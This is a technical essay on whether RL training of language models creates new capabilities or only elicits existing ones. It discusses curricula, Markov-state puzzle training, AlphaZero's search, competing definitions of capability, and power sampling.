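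The calculation assumes that both problems use the same steps. If the longer one also needs a step that the model takes only once in a million attempts, training on the shorter one does not make that step more likely.

Qu and colleagues tested whether training on easy problems generally helps a model learn hard ones. They trained on 256 hard problems together with 256 that the model solved about 30 per cent of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the success rate on hard problems within 32 attempts rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Using even easier problems made the results worse. In a test with one problem of each kind, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning on the hard one, and a related easy problem did less harm.

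They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward while progress on the others stalls. Adding hints to the hard problems reduced the effect because those problems then earned some reward too. But these runs mixed easy and hard problems from the start, so they show that easy problems do not automatically help, and they leave open whether a curriculum that moves from easy to hard would work.

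### Replacing the history with a state

A language model normally chooses its next token based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. Yuan and Xie argue that this history makes RL needlessly hard. They would replace it with a Markov state, a description of the present situation that includes everything relevant to future decisions. In a puzzle, this is the current board. After each move, a transition function computes the new board, and the model sees only that. Different sequences of moves that lead to the same board therefore give the model the same input, so what it learns after one applies to all the others.

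One example is a combination lock with ten positions and two possible moves at each, where a wrong move sends the player back to the start. A small neural network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, but one given the list of past moves had not opened the lock after 800,000.

Their theory bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. For a learner that uses histories, the bound depends on how much more often the best policy produces a given history than the current policy does. This ratio can be enormous, since two possible moves at each of 20 steps give about a million complete histories. For a learner that uses states, the bound contains the same ratio for states, and there may be far fewer states than histories. This bound also includes the term 2H³ε, where H is the number of moves and ε is the probability that the transition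 function errs. With 20 moves and a maximum total reward of 1, this bound is informative only if the transition function errs less than once in 16,000 moves. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning from histories must be slow.

Yuan and Xie then trained Qwen3-4B on Sudoku, Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes into place) and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs). Each model had a short SFT stage followed by GRPO with a reward only for solving the puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in one attempt and within 128 attempts, before and after RL.

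| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 16 / 98 → 94 / 97 | 0.2 / 22 → 2 / 4 | 0.0 / 5 → 0.1 / 7 |
| Every board and every past move | 9 / 96 → 91 / 96 | 1 / 61 → 57 / 67 | 0.3 / 20 → 44 / 55 |
| Current board only | 34 / 100 → 97 / 98 | 0.4 / 28 → 76 / 81 | 0.1 / 11 → 75 / 85 |

On Sokoban and Futoshiki, RL with the current board greatly raised the rate of success within 128 attempts. On harder Futoshiki puzzles outside the training range, the rate rose from 0 to 53 per cent. The models in the first and last rows began with almost the same success rate, so a difference in starting success cannot explain the Sokoban result.

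Most of the improvement on Sokoban came from showing the model the board, and a smaller part came from removing the history. The comparison also puts the usual approach at a disadvantage, since Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason in words before each move. They ruled this out because a model that reasons in words tends to work out the future boards for itself. The model in the first row could therefore neither see the current board nor write it down, which is not how reasoning models normally work.

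At least part of the gain comes from applying lessons from one puzzle to others, rather than from better exploration. In a further test, Yuan and Xie gave the learner the correct advantage for every move, so it no longer had to discover which moves were good. On simple Sokoban puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still reached 94 per cent when given the current board, but only 0.2 per cent when given the move history.

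The method needs a compact state and a reliable way to update it. In these experiments, the true puzzle environment supplied the board during training, and a separately trained model predicted it at test time. Yuan and Xie suggest that the state could be the current code in programming and the lemmas proved so far in mathematics, but they tested the method only on the three puzzles.

### Imported solutions and better search

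Training on solutions from another source can teach the learner a step it would never have sampled, while methods that improve the search still depend on the learner happening to find a success.

| Method | Source of the first successes | Imports solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus or protection of rare tokens | the learner's own samples | no |
| SFT on demonstrations, or LUFFY | a stronger model | yes |
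| Hints from human solutions | the learner's completions of human work | yes, in part |
| Hints from the learner's own solutions | a long earlier search by the same model | no |
| Curriculum | the learner's samples on easier problems | no |
| Markov states | the learner's samples from each state | no, but it needs a transition function |

Hints can come from the model being trained or from another model. Setlur and colleagues compared the two by training Llama on hints cut from its own rare successes and on hints from Qwen3-4B. The two sets worked about equally well, and most of the difference in total compute came from the longer search Llama needed to find its own solutions. On these problems, then, the outside model mainly saved sampling. The experiment included only problems that Llama had eventually solved, so the outside model had little room to do more.

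The *POPE* problems might have included some that the base model could not solve in any practical number of samples, but 128 failed attempts on each are too few to show this. Human hints may have supplied missing steps on some problems and only shortened the search on others. Drawing many more samples from the base model on the problems that became solvable would help distinguish these cases.

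## When does a higher probability count as a new capability?

The argument from the support theorem to the claim that RL creates nothing new needs two premises. The first is that a multiplicative update never gives probability to an output the base policy excludes, which is a theorem for idealised updates. The second is that a model has a capability whenever the outputs that display it are in its support. This second premise is a claim about what "capability" means, and no theorem establishes it.

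### A random generator with every proof in its support

A policy needs more than a correct answer in its support to count as capable. The policy that picks every token uniformly, including one that ends the text, has every working program and a proof of every provable theorem in its support, but that does not make it able to program or prove theorems.

An untrained network has the same support as the pre-trained one, so if the support theorem showed that RL adds no new capabilities, it would also show that pre-training adds none, which is false.

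Stating the premise about capability in terms of effective support makes it reasonable, but the argument then requires that RL cannot expand effective support. This is false, because the exponential tilt can expand it. The argument seems to work only because "support" changes its meaning halfway through.

### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network began with random weights, so it had almost no ability at first. But every legal move was already in its support, because the program set only the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescaled the rest.

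Suppose one legal move in ten is good enough to hold a strong opponent. Random play would then produce 40 such moves in a row about once in 10⁴⁰ games. After nine hours of training and 44 million games of self-play, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. All those games were in the support of the untrained network, but the untrained network could not play chess at that level.

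Tree search was essential to this progress. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations. Each followed a line of play, favouring moves that the network rated highly, that had led to good positions, or that the search had seldom tried. At the end of the line, the network estimated the likely result, and the search updated the average result for each move in the line. The visit counts then gave a new distribution over moves, which was usually much better than the network's own. Training moved the network towards this distribution, and the next search started from the improved network.

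Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured how much search contributed to the strength of AlphaGo Zero, the program's predecessor. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, a 2020 paper, shows that the visit counts approximate the solution of a regularised objective. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes it as

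Σ π(a) · Q(a) − (C/√N) · KL(π₀||π),

where π₀ is the network's policy, Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, N is the number of simulations and C is a constant. The divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the usual RLVR penalty, so the support theorem does not cover it. The penalty also weakens as the search continues. With C = 1 and 800 simulations its weight is about 0.035. If one move wins and all the others draw, the ideal solution gives the winning move at least 96 per cent, however improbable it was at first.

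The real search has to try a move before it can estimate its value. While all moves look equally good, it visits them roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities, so 800 simulations will usually miss a move with a probability far below 1 in 800. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the current position, with a weight of one quarter, and AlphaZero also added noise. With 30 legal moves and that weight, the noise gives each move about seven extra visits on average.

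AlphaZero could also earn rewards from the start, because the rules gave every game a result and its opponent initially played as randomly as it did. One side always wins at Go, and even random chess players sometimes deliver checkmate. The opponent then improved along with the network. If AlphaZero had trained against Stockfish from the beginning, it would have lost practically every game and learned as little as GRPO learns from a group of samples that all fail.

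| Condition | AlphaZero | A language model trained with RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Every permitted output starts above zero | yes | yes, with direct sampling |
| The starting policy earns varied rewards | yes, from random play | only after pre-training, on problems it sometimes solves |
| Search supplies better targets than the policy's own choices | yes | not in ordinary GRPO, though hints and rewards for each step can help |
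| Exact rules score every attempt | yes | for formal proofs, and less completely for programs with tests |
| Choices at each step | usually tens of moves | tens of thousands of tokens |

AlphaZero shows that RL can produce an ability that was merely possible under the starting policy. This result is weak evidence that GRPO would do the same for a language model, because GRPO lacks AlphaZero's search. However, a language model has one large advantage over AlphaZero's randomly initialised network, since pre-training has already made sensible text far more likely than nonsense.

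### Four definitions and one proof

Suppose a base model writes a correct formal proof of some theorem once in a million attempts, and RL raises the success rate to 90%. A computer checks every step, so the successes are not lucky guesses.

| Definition of the capability | Base model | Trained model | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-zero probability | has it | has it | no |
| At least an even chance within 1,000 attempts | lacks it (0.1%) | has it | yes |
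| At least an even chance within a million attempts | has it (63%) | has it | no |
| At least 80% on the first attempt | lacks it | has it | yes |
| Success on new theorems of the same kind | unknown | unknown | depends on further tests |

If capability is defined by success within a budget of attempts, the verdict changes at about 693,000 attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, that is about 7 billion tokens, which someone might use on one important theorem but not on routine work. Whether a model counts as capable then depends partly on money. A definition based on the first attempt avoids this but depends just as much on its threshold, since even the trained model would fail at 95 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, a very low one for practical impossibility and a higher one for reliable success, with a middle region between them. If the lower threshold is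 above one in a million, RL has moved this proof from below the lower threshold to above the higher one.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) draws on the philosophy of abilities to propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A base model with a one-in-a-million success rate at proving a theorem may fail because it continues the prompt as a forum discussion instead of a proof. If a better prompt raised its success rate to one half, it would be odd to credit RL with the ability to prove the theorem. Researchers therefore need to test other prompts before treating a low success rate as inability.

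Proving a single theorem also cannot show transfer, because the trained model may have memorised that proof. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires good average performance over a range of questions and prompts, and requires it to survive small changes of wording. A claim of a new capability must also state the range it covers. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the chess network cannot take a shogi position as input. It can still play chess positions it has never seen, which is surely enough to count as an ability to play chess.

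For the dispute about RL, the most useful test is whether the model can solve problems outside the training set within a stated budget. This test excludes both the random generator and the memorised proof.

### Elicitation and creation

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creation if it changes the set.

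Li and Liu describe training in terms of free energy, a quantity from physics. A response's energy is minus its reward, and the free energy is the average energy plus β · KL(π||q). Minimising it is the same as maximising J, so the solution is again the exponential tilt. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same form if a response's energy is −β log(p/q), where p is its probability in the demonstrations and q is its probability under the base model. This energy diverges when the demonstrations contain a response to which the base model gives zero probability. Li and Liu take this divergence as the point where training stops being mere reweighting.

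| Regime | Before training | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | the model already shows the behaviour under ordinary sampling | demonstrations or preferences that make it steadier |
| Tail reweighting | the behaviour appears only in many samples | a reward or checker that selects the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | sampling seldom gets through a chain of unlikely steps | search, rewards for steps, tools or interaction |
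| Unsupported | the behaviour has probability zero | new information or a different model |

In this scheme, calling a method SFT or RL does not determine whether it creates a capability. SFT on solutions found by search can create one, while RL that stays close to the base model may only elicit one. AlphaZero counts as barrier-crossing discovery, which Li and Liu would credit to the combination of reward and search.

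It is hard to tell a tail from a barrier by repeated sampling. A model that needs 131 steps and gets each right with probability 0.9 writes the proof about once in a million attempts. So does a model that does everything perfectly except for one necessary step, which it takes once in a million attempts. The two have practically the same pass@k for every k, but only the first would gain much from a reward after each step.

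The choice of budget raises another difficulty. Under a user's budget, an ordinary tilt can make a proof accessible and so count as creation, although Li and Liu generally treat such reweighting as elicitation. Under the training run's budget, every answer that RL rewards directly was already accessible, because the run had to sample it. The claim that RL only elicits those answers is then true almost by definition. That claim also doesn't cover answers the run never sampled, such as those to the longer problems in the string-function experiment, which became accessible through shared parameters, without search or tools.

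### Looking at the component skills

Qu classifies a problem by two measurements on the base model. Full-solution support is how often the model completes the whole problem within the largest feasible budget. Primitive coverage is the model's success rate on the weakest component skill, tested separately with everything else supplied.

If the model scores high on both the component skills and the whole problem, Qu expects RL to amplify existing solutions, with large gains in pass@k at small k and little change at large k. If the model has the components but seldom completes a solution, the problem is "composition-limited", and successful training should raise pass@k at large k too. If the model scores low on both, the problem is "acquisition-limited", and the model probably needs further supervised training before RL can help. If the model solves the whole problem but fails on its supposed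 components, this suggests that the test is faulty, because the model may have used another method or memorised the answer.

These measurements can distinguish cases that Li and Liu's sampling test cannot. If the base model can prove every lemma when asked but seldom chooses the right ones in the right order, our theorem is composition-limited. If there is a lemma it cannot prove, the theorem is acquisition-limited and needs a different remedy. However, Qu has no principled way to set the thresholds, and the component tests can be misleading, as they were for operation G in his experiment.

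### The case for mere elicitation

The most persuasive argument for elicitation concerns where the information in a proof comes from. Picking the correct proof out of a million samples takes about 20 bits, while writing out a 1,000-token proof from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600. A checker that selects the base model's rare success therefore supplies very little of the proof. With the random generator, specifying which sample to keep takes as many bits as writing the proof, so the generator contributes nothing. This difference answers the reductio while still allowing that rare solutions can already be in a model.

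*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to reach a target performance. Programs of a few kilobytes got strong results from pre-trained models on mathematics, translation and instruction following. But strong performance often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes before post-training, and less than a kilobyte afterwards. Post-training, which includes more than RL, had made the abilities far easier to reach.

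Some abilities may need no reward to bring them out. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. If the correct proof is a single response with probability one in a million, and the failures are spread evenly over a trillion responses, squaring the probabilities raises the proof's probability to one half. The fourth power makes it almost certain. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that this distribution is also the KL-regularised optimum when the reward is the model's own log-probability. The method works only if correct responses are individually likelier than wrong ones. In the example with four answers, it would make the wrong answer C nearly certain.

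*Reasoning with Sampling* reports that power sampling gives first-attempt results about as good as RL's, but later tests are less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), RL beat power sampling by about 5 to 14 percentage points on AIME problems with two sizes of Qwen model. On AIME 2025, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 9.6 to 13.8 per cent, but always choosing the most likely token gave 13.3. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found gains over ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task reasonably well. So sharpening can recover some of what RL adds, but it leaves much of RL's gain on hard problems unexplained.

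### The reply

Selecting a proof from a million samples solves one theorem, but the next theorem needs another million. Training changes the model, so learning from one problem can reduce the number of samples it needs for others, and later training can build on that improvement.

Suppose a theorem needs three separate lemmas and the base model finds each once in a million attempts. It would find all three in the same attempt once in 10¹⁸ attempts, which is too many to run in practice. If each lemma is also a separate training problem, RL needs about three million attempts on average to find each of them once. If training then raises the success rate on each lemma to 90 per cent, and the model can use the lemmas together, it proves the theorem about 73 per cent of the time. AlphaZero improved cumulatively in the same way, as each search used a network trained on the results of earlier searches.

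Each step may only have amplified something the current model could already do, but the final model proves a theorem that nobody could have obtained by sampling from the base model. Calling the whole process elicitation hides this. This argument depends on someone supplying suitable training problems for the separate lemmas. "Elicitation" seems the right word where RL only makes the model reliably produce a solution that the base model already found once in a few hundred attempts.

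### Forecasting from base-model samples

The views have different implications for anyone who samples from a base model to forecast the result of RL. If any non-zero probability counts as having a capability, every model already has every capability, so there are no new capabilities to forecast.

On the elicitation view, the trained model will solve only problems that the base model can solve within a large budget. This is a good rule of thumb. For the second version of ProRL, the trained model also failed 94 per cent of the questions that the base model failed. The rule gives only an upper limit, since the trained model also failed some questions that the base model had solved.

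If RL can build on its own successes, a forecaster needs samples on the target problems and also needs to know how often the model succeeds on the training problems, which component skills it has, and whether the run will include hints or search. For example, if a training set has 10,000 related theorems, each with a success rate of one in a million, ten passes with 16 samples per theorem make 1.6 million attempts and have about an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one success. An evaluator who draws 64 samples on each of 150 other theorems has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. This is how Qu's test on held-out problems missed the rare successes that Gemma had on its training problems.

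A single success may not be enough to start learning, so even with an exact count of successes, an evaluator could not be sure whether learning would start. To rule out learning from rare successes, the evaluator would have to draw about as many samples as the training run would, from the same problems and with the same decoding settings. It may then be simpler to begin the run and watch whether the reward rises.
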